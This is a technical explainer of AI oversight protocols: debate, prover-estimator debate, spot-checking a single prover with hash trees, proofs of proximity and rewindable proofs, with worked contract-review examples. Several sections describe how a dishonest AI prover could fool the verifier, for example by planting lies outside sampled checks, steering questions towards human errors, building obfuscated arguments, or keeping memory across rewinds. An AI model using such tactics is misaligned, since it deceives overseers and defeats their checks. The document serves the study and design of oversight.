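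The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 similarly lets Bob object that a few changed answers would reverse Alice's conclusion, and she loses if he is right. Under Irving's rule, he would make the same point by changing the answers himself. Under the newer rule, he only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument and doesn't need to know which of her answers are false. But the last step compares Alice's answer with the one people give, so if the debate ends at passage 612 and the lawyers miss the comma, Alice still wins.

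## Spot-checking a single prover

Debate needs a second AI system that can find the flaws in the first one's case and has an incentive to point them out. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on having such a system, so they replaced it with random checks. A single prover records every answer that M would receive, and people check a small random sample of them.

Sampling also stops the AI system from choosing which of M's questions people see, a choice Bob makes in a debate. But people have to answer more questions than in a debate, and the method works only for some computations.

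### When every answer matters

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that a single prover cannot help with every M. The ROM, or random oracle model, is a standard setting in cryptography in which the oracle's answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses.

Suppose M asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. The verifier can ask the oracle only ten questions. A cheating prover picks one of M's questions at random, pretends its answer is the opposite of the real one, and otherwise does exactly what an honest prover would do. Its claim about M's output is always wrong, because changing one answer changes whether the count is odd or even.

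The verifier can notice this only by asking the one question on which the real and imagined answers differ. The imagined answers look just as random as the real ones, so the prover's messages don't reveal which question it is. A verifier that asks ten questions will include it at most 1% of the time, so if an honest prover always succeeds, the cheating prover succeeds at least 99% of the time.

A longer conversation doesn't help, because the cheating prover can keep pretending to be honest in every round. Assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't help either, since cheating takes hardly more computation than honesty. Barbara and colleagues also proved that, for claims of the form "there is a supporting argument that M would accept", the prover's messages have to grow in proportion to the length of that argument, even if the verifier can ask many questions.

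Lawyers' answers are more predictable than coin tosses, but a protocol that treats people as a black box can't use this. A few random checks are also not enough for the strict contract, in which all 1,000 passages must be sound, because they almost always miss a single unsound passage. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists the known ways around the impossibility result: an honest opponent, a robust M, or an oracle that signs each answer.

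### Recording the answers before the draw

Robustness makes spot-checking effective, because a prover who wants a false verdict has to record false answers to more than a fraction ε of the questions, and a random sample will probably include one.

The prover has to commit to the record before the verifier draws the sample, or it could put the false answers outside the sample. Because the record may be too long to send, the prover first sends a short fingerprint of it, computed with a hash function. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and with a good one, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same string.

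In a hash tree, the prover hashes each entry in the record, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one string is left, called the root. To reveal one of 1,000 entries later, the prover sends the entry together with the ten other hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the root. The protocol by Chen and colleagues uses such a tree as follows:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a suitable family.
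2. The prover works out all of M's questions about the contract and the answers to them, builds a hash tree from the list, and sends the root.
3. The prover shows that it knows a record with this root on which M accepts. This means that M asks exactly the recorded questions when it receives the recorded answers, and ends with "fit to sign".
4. The verifier draws 2/ε positions at random, and the prover reveals the question and answer at each one.
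5. The verifier checks each revealed entry against the root and puts the question to a person. The contract passes only if every recorded answer matches the person's answer.

The third step needs no people, because the record already contains the answers and the rest is ordinary computing. Chen and colleagues use a method published by Joe Kilian in 1992 that lets the verifier check the claim with little more work than reading the contract. The prover has to show that it knows a suitable record. Showing only that one exists would prove almost nothing, because the root is so short that many records share it, and some of them would make M accept even though nobody could find them.

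If the prover later revealed an entry that was not in the record it knew, it would have found two inputs with the same hash. The verifier is therefore sampling from a fixed record. If more than a fraction ε of its answers are false, the probability that 2/ε random checks miss them all is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e^(−2) ≈ 13.5%,

because 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε). Chen and colleagues state a looser bound of one half in their theorem, which leaves plenty of room for the tiny chance that the cryptography fails. The verifier can lower the risk by checking more positions, since every further 2/ε checks multiply the chance of missing the false answers by another 13.5%.

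Suppose the client accepts any contract with at least 950 sound passages, and this one has only 900. To get it accepted, the prover has to record "sound" for at least 50 unsound passages, which is 5% of the answers. Forty checks miss all of these about 13% of the time, and 90 checks miss them all about 1% of the time. At ten minutes a passage, 90 checks take a lawyer 15 hours, compared with 167 for the whole contract. If M asked a million questions and tolerated the same share of false answers, 90 checks would still be enough.

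The protocol offers little protection for a borderline contract. If 949 passages are sound, the prover needs only one false answer, and 40 checks find it 4% of the time.

### Protocols without cryptography

A prover could defeat the hash tree if it could find two records with the same root. Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that work even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Both use an interactive proof of proximity, a method for checking a string that is too long to read in full. The verifier reads only a few entries and questions the prover about the rest. It almost certainly rejects the string if more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change to make it acceptable.

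When M fixes all its questions in advance, the string is the true list of M's questions and people's answers. A list is acceptable if it leads M to accept the contract. If M is ε-robust and rejects the contract, the true list is too far from every acceptable list, so the verifier rejects the claim.

Nobody has written down the true list, so the verifier has to ask the prover for entries, and the prover can cheat in two ways. It can give a false answer, which the verifier catches by asking a person. It can also swap the question: when the verifier asks for the entry about passage 612, the prover could show "Is passage 3 sound?", to which a lawyer would correctly answer "yes". But when M fixes its questions in advance, they depend only on the contract, so the prover can use a conventional interactive proof, with no human answers in it, to show that it has revealed the right questions.

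This no longer works when M's questions depend on earlier answers, because working out the right question requires human answers too. An obvious solution is to work backwards one level at a time. The prover would first give a proof of proximity for M's final output, then another to show that the last questions follow from the earlier answers, and so on until it reached questions that depend only on the contract.

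Chen and colleagues explain that this fails because M's choice of questions usually isn't robust, even if its final output is. Changing a few early answers can produce a completely different set of later questions. The extra proof shows only that the revealed questions follow from some list close to the true early answers. There may be many such lists, and the prover can choose one after it learns which later entries the verifier requests.

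For example, suppose M first asks a panel whether English or New York law governs a contract, and then asks whether each clause is valid under that law. Half the clauses are valid only under English law, and the other half only under New York law. The panel is almost evenly split, so changing a few of its answers switches the law. If the verifier asks for three random clauses, the prover can then choose whichever law makes more of them valid, and all three will look valid about a quarter of the time. If the prover had to choose the law first, this would happen only an eighth of the time. More such choices would give the prover a much bigger advantage.

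The solution is to make the prover send a checksum of the list at each level before the verifier asks for any entries. Chen and colleagues build these checksums from error-correcting codes, so that two different lists that are both close to a third never have the same checksum. The prover can still alter a few answers, but the checksum commits it to one altered list. Each proof of proximity must also show that its list matches the checksum. This fixes the list at the first level, which determines the questions at the second level, and so on. If M has *L* levels, the prover can alter at most a fraction ε/*L* of all the answers at each level without being caught. The alterations therefore add up to at most ε, and M's output is still correct.

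This kind of checksum has to be long because it must distinguish all the nearby lists, even against a prover with unlimited computing power. To identify one list of a million yes-or-no answers when up to 10,000 may have changed, it needs 20,000 symbols of 20 bits each, or 50 kilobytes, whereas the root of a hash tree typically takes 32 bytes however long the record is. The extra levels also take more human time, because with ten levels the verifier has to ask people roughly 30 times as many questions as with one.

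### An oracle with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues' fourth protocol needs only one question and doesn't require M to be robust. It works if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders after division by a prime). Two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so one that gives a single false answer must also differ from the oracle at almost every other point.

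Suppose the oracle squares a number and returns the remainder after division by 101. M asks about 1, 2 and 3, and the true answers are 1, 4 and 9, but the prover claims that the third answer is 10. The prover must commit to a polynomial of degree at most 2 that passes through all its recorded answers. The polynomial through 1, 4 and 10 differs from the true one at 99 of the 101 points, all except 1 and 2. If the verifier randomly picks the point 10, for example, the prover's polynomial gives 35 and the oracle gives 100. One random question therefore exposes the lie 98% of the time.

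In the full protocol, the prover commits to two polynomials, *G* and *F*, where *G*(*i*) is M's *i*-th question and *F*(*i*) is the recorded answer. The prover shows that M accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point *u*, gets *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*) from the prover, and asks the oracle whether *F*(*u*) is the right answer to *G*(*u*). With a million questions and an oracle of degree 1,000, an *F* with any wrong recorded answer agrees with the right answers on at most a billion points. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of picking one of those points is about 3 in 10³⁰.

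This doesn't contradict the impossibility result. The cheating prover in that proof needs two oracles that differ in a single answer, and Barbara and colleagues point out that two distinct low-degree polynomials always differ at many points.

However, *G*(*u*) is an arbitrary element of the field and almost never one of M's own questions. The oracle has to return the exact value of the polynomial there, which a lawyer cannot do. A computer can do it for a database, but its calculation would include the database's mistakes. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

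The table compares the four protocols, leaving out constant factors, logarithms and the extra work needed for greater certainty. M asks *q* questions in *L* levels, and its circuit has depth *D*, the length of the longest chain of gates. The contract has length *n*.

| Protocol | Questions to people | Verifier's computing time | Rounds | Can questions depend on earlier answers? | Which provers can it withstand? |
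|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of proximity | 1/ε | ε*qD* + 1/ε + *n* | *D* | No | All |
| Proofs of proximity with checksums | *L*/ε | *L*(ε*qD* + 1/ε + *n*) | *LD* | Yes | All |
| Hash tree | 1/ε | 1/ε + *n* | A fixed number | Yes | Those that cannot break the hash function |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | *n* | log *n* | Yes | Those that cannot break the cryptography |

Of these protocols, the hash tree needs the least human judgement. It avoids the term ε*qD*, which alone comes to a million steps with a million questions, a depth of 100 and an ε of 1%. Guan and colleagues noted in October 2026 that these protocols had no implementation.

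### Hidden checks and signed answers

All four protocols require the prover and verifier to exchange messages, because the verifier must not reveal its random choices too early. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) shows how a prover can send a single proof instead. The prover can also update this proof as the computation goes on, for example during a long conversation with a user, without starting again.

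The setup fixes the positions to check before the prover begins, but only someone with a secret key can find out which recorded answers to check with people. Goldwasser and Kalai also want the chance of a wrong verdict to be negligible, which takes more human answers. If 10% of the recorded answers are false, the verifier needs about 260 checks to reduce the chance of missing them all to one in a trillion.

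The secrecy is hard to avoid. Suppose M takes a majority vote over 1,000 answers, and anyone can work out from the proof which 20 answers the verifier will check. A cheating prover can then make those 20 correct and invent the rest. Goldwasser and Kalai proved that robustness alone is not enough for a proof that anyone can check with few questions if the public setup is much shorter than the input and the verifier makes no random choices. An outside auditor would therefore have to hold the secret key or trust someone who does.

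If the oracle signs its answers, the protocol needs neither a secret key nor a robust M. A digital signature lets anyone confirm that an answer came from the oracle unaltered. Goldwasser and Kalai, and independently Chiesa and colleagues, showed that the prover can then give a short proof that it ran M correctly on signed answers, without the verifier asking any questions. Chiesa and colleagues also showed that such a proof can keep the underlying data secret. For example, an employer could learn that a doctor's signed judgements support the verdict "fit to work at heights" without seeing the medical records.

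This solution is attractive when the oracle is a database, whose owner can sign answers automatically, but much less useful when the oracle is a person. In the other protocols, the prover can predict what lawyers would say, so lawyers spend time only on the checks. But the prover can't predict a signature, so lawyers would have to read every passage that M asks about and sign their answers, which is the 167 hours of work that the protocol was supposed to save. A signature also proves only who gave an answer, so a lawyer who misses the comma in passage 612 will still sign the wrong one.

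### Sharing the error budget with people

Theorems about spot-checking, like most theorems about oversight protocols, assume that people's answers are correct. If people are sometimes wrong, M has to tolerate their errors as well as the prover's lies. The bound below follows from the definition of ε-robustness, but it is not in the paper by Chen and colleagues.

Consider the run of M that the prover has recorded. Let α be the share of its questions that people would answer wrongly, and let β be the share on which the recorded answer differs from what people would say. A recorded answer can be wrong only if people are wrong about that question or the prover has changed their answer. At most a share α + β of the record is therefore wrong. If M is ε-robust with the ideal oracle H\*, its output on this record is correct whenever

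α + β ≤ ε.

Random checks limit only β, because a check finds nothing when people and the prover's record agree on a wrong answer. To be safe, the checks have to show that β is at most ε − α. If β is larger, the probability that *n* checks miss every lie is below (1 − (ε − α))^*n*. About 3/(ε − α) checks bring this probability under 5%, because e^(−3) is just below 5%.

Suppose M tolerates errors in 10% of its answers. If people never err, 30 checks are enough for 95% confidence. If people are wrong about 4% of the questions, only 6% is left for lies, and the verifier needs 50 checks. If they are wrong about 9%, the verifier needs 300 checks, which would take a lawyer 50 hours at ten minutes each. If they are wrong about 10%, the record may contain no lies, and the verifier would have to check every answer to be sure.

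The verifier also has to know α in advance, because the checks don't measure it. Suppose the verifier makes 50 checks and assumes that people are wrong about 4% of the questions, when they are actually wrong about 8%. The checks would probably catch a prover that lied about more than 6% of the answers. One that lied about 5% might get through, and then 13% of the record could be wrong.

As in debate, the prover does best by predicting what people will say. If lawyers misjudge 40 of the 1,000 passages and the prover records the correct answer for all of them, it passes 50 checks only 13% of the time. If it copies the lawyers' mistakes, it always passes, and M still gives the right verdict because it tolerates 10% errors.

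Honest mistakes in prediction can also make the contract fail, since one mismatch is enough. A prover that predicts 99% of the lawyers' answers correctly would have at least one mismatch in 30 checks about a quarter of the time. The verifier could instead allow a few mismatches, for example up to four in 100 checks. This prover would then fail only 0.3% of the time, and one that lies about one answer in ten would pass 2.4% of the time. This requires more human answers, but it is more realistic for people whose answers vary.

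### Steering M towards people's mistakes

α depends only on the contract if M fixes its questions in advance, but if the questions depend on earlier answers, α also depends on which run the prover records. The prover can use a few lies to steer M towards questions that people get wrong, then record people's own answers for the rest.

Suppose M asks 1,000 questions about a contract. The first 20 go to a panel of lawyers, who say whether the contract is standard enough for a checklist. If most of them say yes, the other 980 questions come from the checklist; otherwise, they are about the wording of individual passages. The contract is standard but harmful, and M would reject it with either set of questions even if 10% of the answers were wrong. All the lawyers recognise that it is standard. They would misjudge 20 of the checklist questions but 150 of the questions about wording.

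On the checklist route, α is 2%. That leaves 8% for lies, so a verifier who considers only this route makes 38 checks. But a prover can record "no" for ten of the panel's 20 answers, which sends M down the other route, and then truthfully record what the lawyers would say about the wording. On that route, α is 15% and β is only 1%. The prover passes all 38 checks 68% of the time, with 16% of the answers wrong. M may then accept the contract.

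The α in the bound therefore has to cover every run the prover could record without being likely to get caught. In this example, it would have to be at least 15%, more than M can tolerate, so no number of checks would give a guarantee. Measuring how often lawyers err on the honest run would not reveal the problem.

A prover can sometimes find a run with unusually many human errors even when those errors fall at random. Suppose people misjudge 5% of all possible questions. A given run of 1,000 questions then has about a one in ten million chance of containing at least 90 wrong answers. But if 24 early yes-or-no answers determine all the later questions, M has about 17 million possible runs. If the prover can predict people's errors well enough to search these runs, it can expect to find one or two with at least 90 wrong answers. It needs at most 24 lies to steer M into such a run, which is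 2.4% of the record.

M can make this search harder by asking more people each important early question, so that steering takes more lies. It can also prevent the search by fixing all its questions at the start. But a prover that drafts the contract can instead search for a draft on which people's mistakes alone use up the whole error budget.

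## Rewinding the prover to make checks cheap

A hash tree stops the prover from changing its record after the verifier picks which answers to check. Guan and colleagues found a way to prevent this without cryptography. If the prover is an AI model on a machine the verifier controls, the verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model answers the second question with no memory of the first. They call a protocol that resets the model this way a rewindable interactive proof.

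### How forgetting replaces a commitment

Suppose the client accepts any contract with at least 950 sound passages, and this one has only 900. The verifier checks whether the prover's recorded answers add up to at least 950 and whether a few random entries match a lawyer's answers. A prover that hasn't committed to a record can pass both checks by falsely reporting 50 extra sound passages in the first and answering correctly in the second.

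To give different replies in different checks, the prover has to know which check a question belongs to. If the verifier restores the same state each time and asks only "What is entry 612?", the prover can't tell the checks apart, so it gives the same reply in both. Saving the state therefore fixes a complete list of replies, one for every entry, even though nobody has written the list out.

The soundness proof uses this list. Every prover that the verifier can rewind is equivalent to one that hands over the list in writing before the verifier reads any of it. The verifier is therefore exactly as likely to miss a lie in the list when it rewinds the prover as when the list is written in advance.

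A restored copy of the prover is much like a second, separate prover, because it has no access to the first one's answers. Complexity theorists have studied proofs with several separated provers since 1988, and Guan and colleagues show that any such proof also works with one rewound prover, with no greater chance of error. Converting a rewinding protocol into a two-prover one weakens the guarantee, because the second prover can confirm only one of the first prover's answers. If a rewinding protocol asks the prover 100 questions and accepts a false claim at most a third of the time, the two-prover version is guaranteed only to accept a false claim at most 99.3% of the time.

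M still has to be robust. In the impossibility proof by Barbara and colleagues, the cheating prover pretends that one of M's answers is the opposite of the real one and is otherwise honest. It never contradicts itself, so rewinding can't expose it.

### Reading a transcript that the prover never sends

The protocol applies this idea to a transcript of the whole computation:

1. The prover runs M and records every human answer and the value of every logic gate. It encodes this transcript with an error-correcting code and keeps the result. The verifier saves the prover's state.
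2. The verifier sends random numbers. The prover uses them to compute further strings, which help to show that the transcript follows M's rules and ends in the claimed verdict. It keeps these strings too, and the verifier saves the state after each one.
3. To read one symbol of a string, the verifier restores the state from just after the prover computed that string and asks for that position.
4. The verifier uses a few such symbols to check that the encoded transcript is close to the encoding of a valid one.
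5. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε of M's questions at random. With the prover's help and more rewinding, it recovers the wording and the recorded answer for each, and puts the questions to people. It accepts the verdict only if every answer matches.

A prover might falsify a single gate, such as the last one, to turn "not fit" into "fit". A verifier that read a few entries of a plain transcript would almost certainly miss this. The code makes the encodings of two different transcripts differ in a fixed share of their positions, so a few symbols are enough to tell them apart.

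By the fifth step, the prover has received the questions the verifier picked. But the copy that supplies symbols of the transcript is restored from a point before the verifier picked them, so it can't use this information.

One string also fixes M's questions at every level, so with rewinding the number of human answers needed stays the same however many levels M has. The checksum protocol by Chen and colleagues has to fix each level separately, so the number of human answers it needs grows with the number of levels.

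### Theorem 1.1

Suppose M is a circuit with *S* gates that reads *n* bits and outputs *m* bits. M has to be ε-robust on the contract under review, and each question to people has to be very short compared with the whole computation. Theorem 1.1 then says that an honest prover always gets a correct output accepted, and that no prover gets a wrong one accepted more than a third of the time, even with unlimited computing power. The costs, leaving out constants and logarithms except in the number of rounds, are:

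| Resource | Grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Questions to people | 1/ε |
| Verifier's time for each contract | *n* + *m* + 1/ε |
| Verifier's preparation, once for each M | *n* + *m* + *S* |
| Prover's time | *n* + *m* + *S* + 1/ε |
| Communication | 1/ε |
| Rounds | log(*n* + *m* + *S*) |

The error of one third is the sum of three smaller errors. The verifier accepts a string that isn't close to any valid transcript with probability at most 1/12, and recovers a wrong entry from a valid transcript with probability at most 1/12. The random questions miss all the false answers with probability at most 1/6, because (1 − ε)^(1.8/ε) is at most *e*^(−1.8), or about 1/6. Five runs, each starting from the prover's original state, reduce the total error to 1/243.

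For the contract that needs 950 sound passages, ε is at most 5%, so one run takes 36 passages, or six hours of a lawyer's time. The hash tree also needs a number of human answers proportional to 1/ε, so this is no improvement in human effort. The improvement is in the prover's computation, which grows in proportion to the size of M. Chen and colleagues guarantee only that the prover's work is polynomial, so it could grow as the square or cube of that size.

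The verifier has to read all of M at some point, because two circuits that differ in one gate can give different verdicts. It does this once, in the preparation step, and can then check any number of contracts with the same M.

### Memory outside the saved state

The theorem covers only provers whose whole memory the verifier can restore. The same condition applies to the saved copy of Bob in Irving's protocol. A prover that could add the calendar entry "already asked about passage 612" would still have a record of the question after a rewind. Even a clock might let the prover guess how many questions came before.

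Current tools for AI agents don't provide this isolation by default. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planarian* that restoring an agent's sandbox (the closed environment where it runs programs) does not undo the agent's changes to outside services. Their system tries to reverse those changes, but it then tells the agent what happened in its earlier attempts so that it can do better next time. In a Mario game, an agent that could retry this way scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. A cheating prover would benefit from the same information, so a verifier would have to withhold it.

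The definition also treats the prover as a function that always gives the same reply after the same messages. A language model's replies may vary even when its settings remove deliberate randomness. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can change the arithmetic and therefore the answer. Preventing this slows processing. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%.

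An honest prover can avoid most of this problem by computing its transcript once and looking up the symbols afterwards. If it generated each answer from scratch, it might contradict itself and fail. There is also a small risk of leakage if the verifier sends several questions to one server at the same time, since each question could slightly affect the answers to the others.

### Doing without hash functions

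Removing cryptography protects the verifier if a mathematical assumption behind the cryptography turns out to be false. Researchers had assumed for years that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this assumption in October with a computer-checked proof that its model Claude discovered. The result doesn't by itself break the hash functions in a hash tree, but Guan and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt that oversight should rest on unproven assumptions of this kind.

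Rewinding can also make the prover faster. Guan and colleagues took Flock, a proof system for ordinary computations without human answers, and replaced its hash commitments with rewinding. The new prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest instance.

Part of the gain comes from needing a smaller safety margin. A prover that works alone with a hash function can retry in private until it gets lucky, so Flock is designed to make an attack take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A rewound prover gets one attempt per run, in front of the verifier, so a chance of about one in a trillion that it cheats successfully is low enough. The rewound prover also doesn't have to finish encoding parts of its strings that the verifier never reads.

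It is harder for outsiders to benefit from rewinding, because someone who uses a model over the internet can check a hash but has to trust the operator to restore the model's state.

### Eighty questions instead of 67 million

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on the majority votes described earlier, in which M queries a small classifier on random six-pixel views of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection. The number of queries ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The researchers ran the protocol once on each of 50 images for each number of queries, but left out one image at the second-largest number and three at the largest because those images had too few distinct views.

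They limited the chance of accepting a wrong output to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Instead of repeating the protocol, they made each part of a single run more reliable. This table gives medians for some of the sizes, with times as multiples of the time needed to run M directly:

| Questions in M | Questions the verifier asks | Time to run M directly | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
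| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 × | 4,809 × |
| 16,384 | 75 | 3.7 microseconds | 172 × | 237 × |
| 1.05 million | 76 | 0.24 milliseconds | 4.0 × | 65 × |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 × | 59 × |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 × | 59 × |

The verifier's median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80 at every size, because it depends on M's robustness, not its size. At the largest size, M asked 840,000 times as many questions as the verifier. If each answer took one second, M would need more than two years and the verifier 80 seconds.

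A less robust M would have required many more questions. These circuits tolerate wrong answers to about 31% of their questions. With a tolerance of 5%, the same certainty would take about 550 questions, and with 1%, about 2,800.

The running times are less informative than the question counts because the researchers computed the classifier's answers in advance. Running M directly therefore meant little more than looking up values in a table, and the verifier became faster only above about seven million questions. If each answer were slow to obtain, the verifier would become faster at a much lower number of questions.

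However, the theorem does not count the work of saving and restoring the prover. *DeltaBox* (Dong and Du, 2026) reports that restoring an agent's files and running processes takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, about as long as all the verifier's work on the largest circuit. Restoring the prover this way once for each of the 64 columns the verifier reads from the encoded transcript would take 0.12 seconds. That would cancel out the time saved in this experiment, but it is negligible compared with ten minutes of a lawyer's time.

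Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that a plain majority doesn't need a prover, and that the views were random, not chosen by an opponent. An image with 150 nonzero pixels has about 14 billion possible six-pixel views. Even if the classifier misread only 1% of them, an opponent who could choose the views could fill the largest circuit with misleading ones.

In *AI safety via debate*, two players took turns choosing the pixels for a judge of the same design. The judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. The players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest player could not point to the gap that an 8 would have closed. The honest player still won 88.9% of the debates when the liar had to name a digit in advance, but a single prover that chose all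 the pixels would have no honest opponent.

### Testing a mistaken oracle

The one-in-a-trillion figure is an upper bound on the chance that a lying prover gets a wrong output accepted. It comes from the proof, and the reported runs used honest provers, all of which passed. The bound doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes, because the experiment defines the classifier's answers as correct. In the report's terms, the verifier checks M(H), not M(H\*).

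Suppose an image shows a 4, but the classifier labels 85% of its views as a 9. M accepts "9", and an honest prover can prove that it does. The protocol therefore confirms the wrong digit while working as the theorem guarantees. The experiment contained no such case at the start, because the researchers selected images for which the smallest circuit accepted the right digit. A robustness of 31% means that the classifier labeled about 81% of an image's views correctly and the other 19% incorrectly.

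To test a mistaken oracle, researchers could score each verdict against the digit's true label, which they know but the verifier doesn't. The ideal oracle would then answer "yes" for every view when the proposed digit is the true one. Researchers would need to include images that the classifier usually misreads, and group all the images by α, the share of views on which the classifier is wrong.

For a plain majority, we can already predict the result from the error budget α + β ≤ ε. With the ideal oracle, M stays correct as long as fewer than half of its questions get wrong answers. If α is 30%, that leaves nearly 20% for the prover's lies, and about 130 checks give the certainty used in the experiment. If α is 45%, the same certainty takes about 550 checks. Above 50%, M gives the wrong answer regardless of the number of checks.

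The test would be harder if M's queries depended on earlier answers. M could use its first thousand views to narrow the ten digits down to two, then choose which part of the image to examine next based on those two. For a 4 and a 9, it would examine the top, where the 9 closes its loop. The researchers could then compare an honest prover with one that falsifies a few early answers to steer M towards views that the classifier misreads. They could also let the prover choose some of the views.

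Each run would produce two scores, one for agreement with M(H) and one for agreement with the true label. The theorem predicts that the verifier will almost never accept wrong outputs as long as M is robust with the classifier's answers. The second score would show how many accepted outputs are true, and at what value of α errors start to appear.

The same design would work with people in place of the classifier. *AI safety via debate* suggests choosing a subject on which people's isolated answers tend to be biased. Asking several people each question would also show how often they make the same mistake, which a test with a single classifier can't measure.

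## Recursive debate that forbids fragile arguments

Spot-checking a single prover requires a complete procedure M from the start, and for many claims nobody has written one. In recursive debate, Alice supplies the procedure as she goes. She breaks her claim into sub-claims, the debate moves to one of them, and she breaks that one down too, until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to answer. Because she chooses how to build the argument, she can try to build one whose flaw nobody will find.

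### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate, although both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, one existed for every physics question they had been studying.

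Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly confirm that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one half of this argument is false, but he would have to find a factor to know which half. If he guesses, Alice splits the chosen range again.

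A similar method works for any false claim F in formal logic. Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but Alice doesn't know which, so she can't reveal it. With a slight variation on this step, she can keep splitting the statements and always leave exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and checking one at random finds the false one about 0.1% of the time.

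Honest arguments can look the same to a judge. In both cases, one debater says a long argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step anyone checks is correct. Judges also had to be very precise to evaluate the honest arguments. In Barnes and Christiano's partly expanded examples, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final sub-claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

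Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would expose it when it is wrong. This holds if the argument is small, or if it is wrong only when it has many flaws. The protocols below require Alice to give arguments that have either many flaws or none.

### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposed a way for Bob to win without finding the flaw. He becomes an estimator, who only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true:

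1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false sub-claims.
4. The verifier compares Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one that his new estimates imply. Alice gains points if she named the right direction and loses points if she named the wrong one.
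5. Alice picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the debate continues there.
6. In the last round, a human answer takes the place of Bob's new estimates in the comparison.

Suppose one of the *q* sub-claims in Alice's argument is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 1/*q* chance of being false. To win points, Alice would have to find a sub-claim where his estimate is clearly wrong, which requires finding the flaw, and she would gain almost nothing by guessing.

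When Alice is right and Bob is lying, his estimates must become accurate at some point, or the human answer will contradict them. The points at stake grow each round, so what Alice wins then outweighs whatever she lost before. But this fails if Bob can split a large lie into many tiny ones. If a contract needs 1,000 sound passages, Bob can claim that exactly one is unsound and that each is equally likely to be it. He then calls a perfect contract unfit with certainty, while his estimate for each passage is off by only 0.1%.

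Alice's argument therefore has to be stable. The original paper called its condition (ε, ρ)-stability, where ε was the size of the errors in Bob's estimates, and stated it using the probability of each sub-claim given the earlier ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found that this definition caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, from July 2026, has a simpler condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

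P[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρ · ε.

The protocol has to stay correct however the errors are correlated. Suppose a claim stands if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. If the human answer about each of those 66 papers is independently wrong 10% of the time, errors overturn the majority about once in 5,000 times. If the errors come in groups of 17, just enough to overturn the majority, the same 10% error rate can overturn it 39% of the time.

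In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced a proof that a claim with enough independent evidence always has a stable argument. The corrected paper no longer includes this result, and its condition allows for related errors even when the evidence is independent.

If Alice is truthful and has a stable argument with *d* levels, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). If she answers only a share *s* of questions correctly, a suitable Bob can keep her average reward to about *s*/ρ^(*d*+1). She therefore earns the most by being right as often as possible. The limit on a dishonest Alice's reward holds only on average over all questions.

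To guarantee that a trained Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly when ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, the theorem requires her to have stable arguments, with sub-claims she can answer, for all but about one question in 410,000. Bob's computation also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per step. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99.

Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's. The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply to it. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training.

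*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train models this way. Two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model debated questions about passages of several thousand words, and larger models stood in for people at the end. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than becoming truthful. Guan and Hou argue that ordinary training may not reach the equilibrium in the theory. However, the models were very small, and they trained Bob to make accurate estimates rather than to maximise his reward under the protocol, so the result is weak evidence of how stronger models would behave under the real rules.

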